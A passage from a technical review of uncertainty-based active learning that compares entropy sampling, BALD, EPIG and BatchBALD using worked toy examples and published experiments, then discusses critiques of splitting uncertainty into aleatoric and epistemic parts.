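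Linander and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the grid used 10,000 labelled images, ten times as many as the learner acquired. Someone who had those labels would do better to train on them. The researchers suggest building the grid from the current training set instead, but did not test this.

Selecting the examples with the lowest expected accuracy means selecting those with the highest chance of error. Least confidence does the same, but estimates this chance from the ensemble's own probabilities. Both successful scores therefore favor likely mistakes, whatever their cause. Such scores should have the same weakness as entropy sampling in a noisy pool, but tests on clean images do not reveal it.

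The measurements by Linander and colleagues also suggest why disagreement might be a poor guide for some image models. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, their fully connected networks classified 45% of the test images correctly, and disagreement made up only about 4% of their total uncertainty. For convolutional networks, which classified 75% correctly, the share was about 13%. Since the better design could classify many of the same images, much of the uncertainty attributed to noise in the weaker ensemble came from a limitation its members shared. A score based on their disagreement largely missed that limitation.

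*Deep Active Ensemble Sampling For Image Classification* (2022) makes the related argument that ensemble-based selection explores too little because the members are not diverse enough, and that larger ensembles do not solve the problem. It proposes a method in which the members share a prior, and reports that this method outperformed ordinary ensembles by significant margins in several settings.

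### Flexible and rigid learners

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most heavily repeated test, using small tables of data instead of images. They took ten two-class data sets from the UCI repository, each with 197 to 4,601 examples, and randomly split each into 10% for initial training, 80% for the pool and 10% for testing. The learner chose examples until the entire pool was labelled. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times and averaged the accuracies. Their epistemic score was the plausibility-based one, which needs no ensemble.

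The experiments compared three kinds of learner. A Parzen window classifier predicts from the labelled examples within a fixed distance of the input, so if six of ten neighbours are positive, it gives the positive class a probability of 0.6. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input's features and predicts from the labelled examples that reached the same endpoint, or leaf. Both learn locally, so a label in one region has little effect on predictions in distant ones. Logistic regression instead fits one linear boundary to all the data.

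With Parzen windows, the epistemic score did best and the aleatoric score did worst, with entropy sampling and random choice in between. Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvement over entropy sampling as modest but "quite consistent". With decision trees, entropy sampling did worse and the epistemic score had a clearer advantage. With logistic regression, the three uncertainty scores performed about equally, and all did significantly better than random choice.

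Local learners resemble the earlier pool of coins, because each leaf has its own count of positive and negative examples. Applying the scores to three possible leaves shows how they differ:

| Labels in the leaf | Predicted probability | Entropy (bits) | Epistemic score | Aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 positive | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
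| 60 positive, 40 negative | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

The aleatoric score ranks the leaf with 100 labels first, although one more label there would hardly change the estimate. Entropy ranks that leaf a close second and the leaf with a single label last. The epistemic score ranks the single-label leaf above the one with 100 labels.

The first row also shows that entropy sampling was at a disadvantage in this experiment. The classifiers predicted the raw proportion of positive labels, so a single positive example gave a probability of 1 and an entropy of 0. An ensemble that sampled the posterior would give a mean prediction of about 2/3 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. With such an ensemble, entropy sampling would be much less likely to neglect a leaf with a single positive example, and the epistemic score's advantage would probably be smaller. Windows with no labels did not contribute to the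 difference, because Nguyen and colleagues gave them the maximum value under every score.

Nguyen and colleagues got similar results with a second definition of epistemic uncertainty, called credal uncertainty, which is based on the range of probabilities given by a set of plausible models. The credal and epistemic scores rank these ranges similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.86, and the credal score performed almost as well.

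They attribute the pattern to how restrictive each learner's assumptions are, with logistic regression as the extreme case. To test this, they limited decision trees to a depth of 2, 3, 5 or 10 questions on two of the data sets. Deeper trees can represent more complicated boundaries. As the depth limit increased, the epistemic score did better relative to entropy sampling and the aleatoric score did worse. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between learners, because only the flexibility of the trees changed. However, two data sets are a narrow basis for a general rule.

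Some learning curves rose and then fell as the pool ran out. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a good score selects the informative examples first and leaves the noisy or misleading ones until last, when they lower accuracy. A learner could avoid the drop by stopping once epistemic uncertainty is low for everything left in the pool, and their results suggested that this could work. A threshold on entropy would be less suitable because noisy examples would keep entropy above it.

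The 1,000 repetitions make it unlikely that lucky splits explain the differences between scores. But all ten data sets have two classes and numerical features, so the results may not carry over to image classification with many classes.

### Disagreement about the class or about its probability

In their December 2025 paper, Hofman and colleagues compared three epistemic scores with one another, based on the log loss (the mutual information that BALD uses), the Brier loss and the zero-one loss.

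The experiments compared the three scores on MNIST, pictures of clothing and four sets of small medical images, including blood cells and tissue. Each experiment began with between 100 and 1,000 labels and added the same number in each of 50 rounds. The models were small networks with Monte Carlo dropout before the final layer, and 20 random passes per image served as the ensemble members' predictions. On MNIST, blood cells and tissue, choosing by the zero-one score reached a given error rate with the fewest labels, and it also performed well on the other three sets. All results were averages over three runs.

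Hofman and colleagues explain the result much as they did in 2024. When every plausible model already favours the same class, another label may improve the probabilities without changing any decision, and the zero-one score ignores such examples.

Hofman and colleagues measured success by the share of images classified correctly, which favoured the zero-one score. A different score might be best for someone who needs accurate probabilities. The researchers also compared epistemic scores only with one another, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them beats entropy sampling or random choice.

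The results of Gal and colleagues fit the same pattern. Least confidence is the total uncertainty under the zero-one loss, and entropy is the total under the log loss. Reaching 5% error took 60 fewer labels with least confidence than with entropy, and 20 fewer with the epistemic part of entropy. Both differences come from three runs, but they suggest that matching the score to the final task can matter more than removing the aleatoric part.

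The best score for detecting unfamiliar images is not necessarily the best for choosing what to label. The zero-one score had been better for labelling, but mutual information was better at detection in a separate test by Hofman and colleagues. They trained five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and measured how often an image from another collection received a higher epistemic score than a familiar one. For photographs of house numbers, this happened 87% of the time with mutual information and 78% with the zero-one score.

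### What predicts the gain

The comparisons with entropy sampling differ in several ways at once:

| Comparison | Label noise | Source of the epistemic score | Epistemic score compared with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houlsby and colleagues, noisy block | High in one region | Gaussian process posterior | Clearly better |
| Houlsby and colleagues, real data | Apparently low in many sets | Gaussian process posterior | Equal or slightly better |
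| Gal and colleagues, MNIST | Low | Dropout | 6% fewer labels |
| Nguyen and colleagues, windows and trees | Not controlled | Plausibility of models | Better, most clearly for trees |
| Nguyen and colleagues, logistic regression | Not controlled | Plausibility of models | No difference |
| Chitta and colleagues, photographs | Not controlled | Eight-member ensembles | Not superior, according to Linander and colleagues |

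Noise that varies across the pool has the clearest effect. The most direct evidence comes from the artificial data sets of Houlsby and colleagues, who knew where the noise was. The seafloor experiment also supports this, but it did not include entropy sampling, so it cannot show the size of the effect. A more convincing test would take one real data set, randomise the labels in part of it, and compare both scores as the noisy part grew. Randomising labels evenly across the whole set would be less useful, since equal noise could leave the two rankings almost the same.

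Duplicates should increase the effect of noise, since entropy sampling may label every copy of an ambiguous example, while BALD would soon stop selecting them. If the copies have a clear label, either method should stop selecting them after one or two labels. This assumes that the learner retrains after every label. When it selects 100 examples at once, identical copies receive identical scores, so BALD can waste a batch on them just as entropy sampling can.

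Flexibility matters because a rigid model soon becomes certain, even when it is wrong. The tree-depth experiment is the best evidence for this. Large neural networks are flexible in principle, but an ensemble of them may not disagree usefully, because its members may make the same mistakes or disagree less as the networks grow.

A poor ensemble is also likely to harm the epistemic score more than entropy, because the epistemic score is often a small difference between two large numbers, the total entropy and the members' average entropy. For the convolutional networks of Linander and colleagues, the average was about 87% of the total. Overestimating that average by 5%, with the total correct, would make the epistemic term about a third too low. For the fully connected networks, the same error would reduce it to zero. Such errors would affect the ranking only if they varied from image to image.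 Entropy sampling avoids this problem because it uses the total directly.

A score that favours the wrong examples may do little better than random choice, or worse. With Parzen windows, the aleatoric score did worse than random choice. On MNIST, the mean standard deviation needed only slightly fewer labels than random choice to reach 10% error. Random choice also keeps the training set representative of the pool, whereas choosing by a score produces a biased sample. Where scores did work, switching to one from random choice saved more labels than choosing between them. Random choice needed 835 labels to reach 5% error on MNIST, while entropy sampling needed 480 fewer and BALD saved another 20.

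## Learning about the model or about the predictions that matter

BALD ranks examples by how much their labels would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Houlsby and colleagues defended this aim on the practical grounds that knowledge of the parameters is useful for any later task and that calculating a label's effect on later predictions takes too much computation. Both arguments are weaker now, because large models have many parameters that hardly affect the predictions anyone needs, and researchers have found a way to estimate, with fairly little computation, how much a label would reduce uncertainty about those predictions.

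### Information that changes no useful prediction

Suppose a company wants a classifier that recognises complaints among its emails. Nearly all the emails are in English, and a few are in Portuguese. An ensemble has four members, one for each combination of two readings of an English phrase and two readings of a Portuguese phrase. The company can pay for one label now, and will later use the classifier on other English emails with the same phrase. The table gives each member's probability that an email is a complaint.

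| Email | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English candidate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Portuguese candidate | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Later English email | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

BALD ranks the Portuguese email first because the members disagree about it more confidently. Labeling it would almost settle what the Portuguese phrase means. But of the two members that call it a complaint, one gives the later English email 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, so the mean prediction for that email stays at 0.5 whatever the label is. If the company labels the English candidate and it is a complaint, the mean prediction for the later email rises to 0.82.

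*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process to show that the gap between information about the model and information about the predictions that matter has no upper limit. In its example, an unknown function's values at two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²), and the aim is to predict the function between 0 and 1. The learner makes M noisy observations, at M, 2M and so on up to M². Each provides about half a bit of information about the function, so the total grows without limit as M increases, while the information about the function's values between 0 and 1 approaches zero. When M is 10, the learner gains about 5 bits, but even its nearest observation, at 10, has a correlation of only e⁻⁸¹ with the function's value at 1.

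A Gaussian process is most uncertain far from its data, so BALD tends to pick inputs at the edges. Its formula doesn't include any information about which inputs the model will meet. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the effect of this on an artificial problem with two classes and two-dimensional inputs, drawing the pool and the test inputs from the same distribution. The model trained on BALD's choices still became less accurate as the pool grew, because a larger random sample contains more extreme points for BALD to pick. In tests with 100,000 candidates and 50 labels, repeated 100 times, BALD did far worse than random choice.

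Bickford Smith and colleagues doubt that removing outliers from the pool beforehand works in general, because a rare input can share features with common ones, in which case its label is worth having.

### Expected predictive information gain

Their alternative is to score a candidate by what its label would tell about the labels of the inputs that matter. Write x for the candidate and y for its label. Let x* be a target input, drawn at random from the inputs the model is meant to handle, and y* its label. The expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, is

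EPIG(x) = average over x* of [ H(y*) − E_y[H(y* | y)] ].

The first term in the brackets is the entropy of the current prediction for the target input, and the second is its expected entropy once the learner has seen y. Their difference is the mutual information between y and the target's label. The formula has the same structure as BALD's, with the target's label in place of the parameters.

In 1992, MacKay proposed nearly the same score for a fixed set of inputs and called it mean marginal information gain. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) revived the score and gave it its present name. The paper also examined a joint version, which measures information about the parameters but discounts any that is irrelevant to a given set of test inputs.

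An ensemble can estimate EPIG for a candidate as follows:

1. Draw a sample of target inputs.
2. For each target input, multiply every member's probabilities for the candidate's label by the same member's probabilities for the target's label, then average the products over the members. This gives a joint probability for each pair of labels.
3. Multiply the two mean predictions together, which gives the joint probabilities that would hold if the labels were unrelated.
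4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the first set of probabilities from the second, and average it over the target inputs.

In the email example, the mean prediction is 0.5 for every email, so two unrelated labels would both be "complaint" with probability 0.25. For the English candidate and the later English email, the average of the members' products is 0.41, and the EPIG is 0.32 bits. For the Portuguese candidate, the average is exactly 0.25, and the EPIG is 0. Step 2 distinguishes the two candidates because it keeps track of which member made which prediction. The amount of disagreement about each email separately does not show whether members who agree about one email also agree about the other.

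The score also depends on how common each kind of input is. If 1% of later emails contained the Portuguese phrase, the Portuguese candidate would score about 0.01 bits. It would score higher than the English one only if more than 27% of later emails contained the phrase.

*Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth, 2024) proves that EPIG cannot exceed BALD. Once the parameters are known, one label provides no information about another, so a label can provide information about the target only through the parameters. The paper describes EPIG as a filtered version of BALD that keeps only the information relevant to the task.

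EPIG removes much of the computational obstacle that Houlsby and colleagues saw. For classification, labelling the candidate with the highest EPIG is also expected, under the model's own probabilities, to give the lowest log loss on the target inputs. Older methods with this aim often retrained the model for each hypothetical label, whereas EPIG only recombines predictions that the ensemble members have already made. With M members and T target inputs, EPIG's computation per candidate still grows in proportion to M × T, compared with M for BALD.

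Small ensembles cause more problems for EPIG than for BALD, because with only a few members, predictions on two unrelated questions can appear to vary together. If the company had only members 1 and 4, they would disagree about both phrases in the same direction, so the Portuguese candidate would have an EPIG of 0.51 bits instead of 0 and would again rank first. The 2023 experiments avoided this by using 100 dropout passes for neural networks and 5,000 posterior samples for the Gaussian process. A deep ensemble of five networks estimates much less precisely which predictions vary together.

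*When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG without an ensemble, using pretrained models for tabular data, which take labelled examples as part of their input. The method adds the candidate to those examples with each possible label in turn and checks how the prediction for the target changes. The score is 0 exactly when no label would change that prediction.

EPIG also requires a decision about which inputs matter. The simplest choice is to sample target inputs from the pool. If the organisation has examples of the inputs the model will be used on but cannot label them, for privacy reasons for instance, it can use them as targets and label other inputs. If it knows only how common each class will be, it can weight its sampling from the pool to match those proportions.

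Even with the right targets, EPIG can overlook labels that would improve later choices. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG doesn't account for learning a Gaussian process's hyperparameters, which determine, among other things, how quickly the function varies. A learner with the wrong hyperparameters will misjudge which inputs are informative about which others, so it may be worth using early labels to learn the hyperparameters.

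### Tests of EPIG against BALD, entropy and random choice

EPIG performed well on the artificial problem with 100,000 candidates, where BALD failed. Bickford Smith and colleagues then compared the two scores on three data sets from the UCI repository (telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings). They used random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, and neural networks with dropout. With 300 labels and 20 repetitions, EPIG was clearly better than BALD in some cases and about equal in others.

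Their tests on MNIST digits varied how well the pool matched the task. In the first version, every digit was equally common in the pool and the test set. This favours random choice, which samples digits in the same proportions as the test set. In the second, the digits 0 to 4 made up 9% of the pool but half of the test set. In the third, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, and annotators marked the other eight as "neither". EPIG beat BALD and random choice in all three versions, by a wide margin in the third. It also beat entropy sampling.

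In those runs, EPIG had a sample of the true target inputs, which BALD could not use. When the researchers withheld this sample and drew the targets from the pool instead, EPIG did almost as well. This is surprising for the third version, where four fifths of the pool was irrelevant to the task. The model may easily learn to answer "neither" for most of those irrelevant digits, which then add little uncertainty to the average.

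In the 2024 study, Bickford Smith and colleagues tested whether the same result holds for models that have already learned from unlabelled data. They trained an encoder, a network that converts each image into a list of numerical features, without any labels, then kept it fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. This setup is closer to the theory behind BALD and EPIG, which both assume that the model makes an exact Bayesian update on each new label. That assumption is a poor description of retraining a large network but a better one of training a small classifier. The setup also cut the time for one round of training and selection with EPIG on CIFAR-10 from about 42 minutes to 29 seconds.

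The pretrained models were much more accurate than those trained on labels alone, but BALD did not reliably beat random choice at selecting which examples to label for them. EPIG beat random choice on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of simple drawn shapes. Across four combinations of encoder and classifier on MNIST, BALD was convincingly better than random choice in only two, while EPIG's advantage was fairly stable. The main classifier in these tests was a random forest. Its fully grown trees usually give one class a probability of 1, which makes BALD equivalent to entropy sampling, so BALD's poor results apply to entropy sampling too.

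The largest experiment used ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes merged into ten groups, such as birds, boats and dogs, and an eleventh for everything else. The pool had equal numbers of images from each original class, and 747 of those classes belonged to the eleventh group. If images were chosen at random, about three quarters of them would therefore come from this group, which was rare in the test set. EPIG led to more accurate predictions than BALD, entropy sampling and five other methods, including three that pick images to cover the range of the pool.

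The team that developed EPIG ran all of these comparisons, and several of the pools contained irrelevant material by design. Web-scraped collections also contain such material. The gap between EPIG and BALD should be smaller in a pool that has already been cleaned, and Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little benefit from active learning with pretrained models partly because their pools were so clean.

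### Disagreement as a forecast of future uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the part that more data would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* takes that definition literally and examines how well the usual measure matches it. It starts from a decision and its loss, and defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action could achieve under the model's current beliefs. Under the log loss, this is again the entropy. The reducible part is how much this uncertainty would fall, on average, if the learner kept collecting data forever.

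How far the uncertainty would fall depends on which data the learner collects and how the model updates. If the company labels only English emails, for example, it will never resolve the uncertainty about the Portuguese phrase. The formula for mutual information includes neither factor, since it uses only the ensemble members' current predictions.

On this account, mutual information estimates the long-run fall in entropy. The members' average entropy estimates what would remain after unlimited data, because the data should by then have singled out one setting of the parameters, and each member is a guess at that setting. If the data do single one out, the average is the best estimate in terms of expected squared error under the model's current distribution over parameters. That distribution can be far from the truth when the model has seen little data, which is when active learning relies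 on it most.

Suppose the coin in the earlier example is fair and the learner has seen a single head. Its prediction has an entropy of 0.918 bits, and the mutual information, which is the expected fall in entropy after unlimited tosses, is 0.197 bits. But the entropy would actually rise by 0.082 bits, to 1 bit, because unlimited tosses would establish that the coin is fair.

| What the 0.197 bits might estimate | True value (bits) | Error (bits) |
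|---|---|---|
| Fall in the entropy of the prediction after unlimited tosses | −0.082 | 0.279 |
| Information about the bias from one more toss | 0.123 | 0.074 |

The second row is closer, though not exact. The learner gives another head a probability of 2/3, and a second head would narrow down the bias more than a tail would. Because the true probability is only 1/2, the next toss will narrow it down less, on average, than the learner calculates.

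*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports the same pattern in simulations of a fair coin and of a number with bell-curve noise. Mutual information was closer to the value of the next observation for learning the parameters than to the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty. Each model was given 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, and both squared errors, averaged over 50 repetitions, shrank as data accumulated. The researchers do not present the pattern as a general law, and these simulations used very simple models with correct assumptions.

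With neural networks, the error can go the other way, and reducible uncertainty can be classed as noise. Bickford Smith and colleagues trained networks on 10 MNIST digits and again on 10,000, and computed the usual decomposition for the test images each time. With both ten-member deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, much of the uncertainty classed as noise after training on 10 digits was gone after training on 10,000. Most handwritten digits are easy to read, so nearly all of the uncertainty had been reducible.

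In the active learning experiments that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* examines, BALD chose better examples than entropy sampling. This is puzzling because, if almost all the uncertainty in a clean data set is reducible, total entropy forecasts the long-run fall in uncertainty better than the mutual information that BALD uses. The paper's explanation is that active learning adds a few labels at a time, so what matters is how much the model learns from the next label, and mutual information estimates that more accurately.

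The explanation fits the evidence, but the simulations measured the size of the errors, whereas a learner that ranks a pool uses only the order of the scores. A direct test would check which quantity mutual information orders best. The size of the errors does matter for the stopping rule that Nguyen and colleagues suggested, because a learner that counts epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric would stop too early.

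*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends choosing labels by specifying a quantity of interest and estimating how much the next few labels would reduce uncertainty about it, rather than by asking what unlimited data would do. This gives BALD if the quantity is the model's parameters and EPIG if it is the labels of target inputs. This approach still supports ranking by disagreement, but the argument no longer depends on correctly dividing uncertainty into permanent epistemic and aleatoric parts.

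### Near-duplicates in a batch

Both scores assume that the learner retrains after every label. In practice, it usually requests labels for a whole batch of examples, chosen because they have the highest individual scores. The batch can contain near-duplicates, and once one of them is labeled, labeling the others adds almost nothing.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole, by the mutual information between all its labels together and the parameters. For a batch of b examples,

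BatchBALD = H(y₁, …, y_b) − E_θ[H(y₁ | θ) + … + H(y_b | θ)].

The first term is the entropy of all the labels taken together, and the second is the sum of the average entropies that BALD also uses. For a single example, the joint score equals the BALD score. For a larger batch, adding up the BALD scores counts any shared information more than once, so the sum is at least as large as the joint score.

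Suppose the company's pool also contains an exact copy of the Portuguese email, and it can label two emails:

| Batch | Sum of BALD scores (bits) | BatchBALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese email and its copy | 1.84 | 0.98 |
| Portuguese email and English email | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Choosing the two emails with the highest individual scores selects the copies, and the second copy adds only 0.06 bits. BatchBALD selects one email of each kind. Their joint score is exactly the sum of their individual scores, because knowing one label doesn't help predict the other.

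BatchBALD still has BALD's other fault. If the company could afford only one label, BatchBALD would also pick the Portuguese email before the English one. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that neither BALD nor BatchBALD works well when some classes are much more common than others in the test set, since neither accounts for the distribution of the inputs.

A pool of 10,000 examples has about 3 × 10³³ possible batches of ten, too many to compare, so BatchBALD builds the batch greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring example and repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score most. Adding an example to a larger batch raises the joint score by no more than adding it to a smaller one would have. For any measure with this property, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

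The joint entropy is the slowest part to compute because it sums over every combination of labels. Ten examples with ten classes each have 10 billion combinations. Kirsch and colleagues computed the entropy exactly for roughly the first four examples in a batch and used 10,000 sampled combinations after that. With dropout, they also had to switch off the same parts of the network for every image in a given pass. Otherwise each image would get predictions from a different set of members, and the correlations between the labels would be lost.

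They repeated the MNIST experiment of Gal and colleagues, adding ten digits per round. The table gives the median number of labels over six runs, with the quartiles in brackets.

| Selection score | Labels for 90% accuracy | Labels for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BatchBALD | 90 (70–110) | 200 (190–230) |
| BALD, ten highest scores | 120 (120–170) | 250 (250 to over 300) |

BatchBALD with batches of ten performed almost as well as choosing one digit at a time and took much less total time. With batches of 40, its accuracy dropped slightly, while BALD's dropped a great deal. Avoiding redundancy saved 50 labels in reaching 95% accuracy, more than Gal and colleagues saved by using BALD instead of entropy sampling. Implementation details mattered even more. Kirsch and colleagues also used BALD, but with a different network and training routine they needed 85 fewer labels than Gal and colleagues.

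The effect of duplicates was clearest when Kirsch and colleagues put three slightly altered copies of every digit into the pool. BALD then did worse than random choice, and BatchBALD was unaffected. On a set of 47 kinds of letters and digits, with batches of five and no deliberate copies, BALD again failed to beat random choice. It selected too few examples of some classes, while BatchBALD selected more evenly across classes and beat both BALD and random choice. The gain was smaller for a pretrained network on CINIC-10, a collection of 270,000 small photographs. BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 that BALD needed.

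Batches in large projects can contain hundreds or thousands of examples, and at that size even the sampled calculation becomes slow and noisy. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, developed an approximation to BatchBALD that is faster for large batches, and tested it on images and text. *Bayesian Batch Active Learning as Sparse Subset Approximation* (2019) starts from the posterior the learner would reach by labelling the entire pool, and looks for a small batch that would produce a similar one.

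*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) replaces the labels in the calculation with class probabilities. Labels are partly noise, but enough data could in principle remove all uncertainty about the probabilities, so that uncertainty is purely epistemic. The method treats the probabilities as Gaussian, so it can compute their joint entropy without listing combinations of labels. The entropy depends on the determinant of a covariance matrix, which records how the members' predictions for each pair of examples vary together. If a batch contains two copies of the same example, the determinant is 0 and the entropy is minus infinity, so the learner would never choose both.

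Adding some randomness is a remedy that takes much less computation. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, draw the batch at random, giving examples with higher scores or ranks a better chance. They reason that the scores would change as soon as the first labels arrived, so the exact order of the current scores is not very reliable beyond the first few picks. Suppose a pool has 100 copies of an example that scores 0.9 bits and 900 different examples that score 0.3 bits each. Picking the ten highest scores would select only copies. If the chance of selection is proportional to the score, copies make up a quarter of the draws on average, or two or three in a batch of ten.

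This method takes almost no computation beyond scoring each example. Kirsch and colleagues found that it outperformed taking the highest scores and was competitive with batch methods that need much more computation, and concluded that there is no reason to take the highest scores in practice. Since the method needs only one number per example, it can spread out a batch chosen by entropy or EPIG as easily as one chosen by BALD. Comparisons that take the ten or hundred highest scores in each round therefore test both the score and this way of choosing a batch. A score that gives high values to clusters of similar examples will look worse in them than it would if examples were labeled one at a time.

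## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured apart

BALD subtracts the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions from the entropy of their mean prediction. The average is meant to measure noise, and the difference is meant to measure missing knowledge. Some critics argue that the formulas lack properties that any measure of noise or missing knowledge should have. Other critics have computed both estimates for real models and found that inputs that score high on one nearly always score high on the other.

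### Properties that a measure should have

Wimmer and colleagues describe a learner's belief about an input as a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities. For a coin, this is a distribution over its bias. They list properties that measures of uncertainty should have:

- Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the learner is certain of the bias.
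- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest if every bias is equally likely, which stands for complete ignorance.
- Spreading the belief out around the same mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty, or at least doesn't lower them.
- Moving the belief towards a fair coin, without changing its shape, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty, or at least doesn't lower them.
- Moving the belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

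Mutual information can be higher for a learner who knows something than for one who knows nothing. For a coin that the learner knows nothing about, it is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits of the total uncertainty count as noise. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner knows that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed and considers both equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

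Using another loss does not help. The epistemic term is 0.17 for the unknown coin and 0.50 for the coin with two equal sides under the Brier loss, and 0.25 and 0.50 under the zero-one loss. This property conflicts with the one about spreading. Suppose each possible bias θ of the unknown coin is replaced with 1 (always heads) with probability θ, and with 0 (always tails) otherwise. This spreads the belief out without moving its mean, and the result is the coin with two equal sides. A measure that always rises as the belief spreads must therefore be higher for that coin than for the unknown one. A measure can have both properties only if it gives the two coins the same value.

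Wimmer and colleagues also list the spreading property among those that mutual information violates, but this is a mistake. The total depends only on the mean, so it stays the same, while the average entropy falls because entropy is a dome-shaped function. The difference between them can only grow. (Total uncertainty does violate the strict version, since spreading the belief leaves it unchanged.)

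Mutual information does lack the last property, because the same spread gives a higher value when the mean is closer to 0 or 1. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, defend this behaviour. Variance has the property, but the variance of a class probability with mean μ cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). A rare disease with a mean probability of 0.01 therefore has a variance below 0.01, however strongly the members disagree. Toure and Stephens divide the variance by 2μ and sum over the classes, which approximates mutual information and gives disagreement about rare classes more weight than variance does.

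For regression, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes measures that satisfy a revised list of properties, though they satisfy one only in its weak version. The revised list replaces the requirement about complete ignorance with a rule that a flatter, more spread-out belief has higher uncertainty than a more concentrated one. Alamri and colleagues reject such lists altogether because they derive the measures from the choice of loss.

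### Noise estimates under ignorance

The objection to the aleatoric estimate is harder to answer. A learner who knows nothing about a coin can infer only that its true noise lies between 0 and 1 bit. The 0.72-bit estimate averages over the learner's beliefs, and Wimmer and colleagues point out that it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value.

Suppose one coin is fair and another always lands heads. Before any toss, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty is 0.72 bits for both. After 20 tosses of each, with the fair coin landing heads half the time, the estimate is 0.97 bits for the fair coin and 0.24 bits for the other. After 200 tosses of each, it is 0.996 and 0.04 bits. The actual noise in the coins stays at 1 bit and 0 bits, but the estimate can rise or fall as the learner's knowledge improves.

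Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Before training, a learner's total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both have the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even for a fair coin. Subtracting an ideal epistemic measure from the total would therefore give at best a lower bound on the noise.

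These objections matter less for choosing what to label. Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues introduced mutual information into active learning for a different purpose, to reduce uncertainty about the parameters. For that purpose, the ranking of the two coins is right. One toss of the coin with two identical sides reveals everything about it, while one toss of the unknown coin gives only 0.28 bits. Repeated tosses would eventually reveal more about the unknown coin than about the other, but the score measures only the information expected from the next label.

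The entropy-based split is still in use. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, calls it the standard practice for models that give a distribution over class probabilities, and also cites the criticism of it.

### Correlated estimates on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the first benchmark of how well uncertainty methods keep the two kinds apart. It covers nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, give a distribution over class probabilities, from which a formula can compute separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it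 was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. A decomposition based on other losses gave similar results.

Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a model has seen fewer of them and should also know less about them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues used images that several people had labelled, and took the annotators' disagreement as the true noise. This disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.45 with the models' epistemic estimates, so they attributed the rest of the correlation between the estimates to the formulas. The 0.45 figure is uncertain, because nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of these images, and random error in either quantity would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

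They also found two estimates with a correlation of only 0.15, the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance was the best method for detecting slightly corrupted images and was unrelated to the annotators' disagreement. However, the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity they tested, and its lead disappeared with more severe ones.

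Nearly every method measured aleatoric uncertainty poorly. The correlation between each method's best uncertainty estimate and the annotators' disagreement was mostly between 0.37 and 0.46.

### Changing one quantity at a time

If noisy inputs also tend to be unfamiliar, accurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty will be correlated, so a high correlation does not prove that a decomposition has failed. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and proposes two other requirements. An estimate is consistent if it changes with the quantity it is supposed to measure, and orthogonal if it does not respond to changes in the other one. Consistency alone is not enough, because total uncertainty rises with both noise and ignorance and would pass as an estimate of either.

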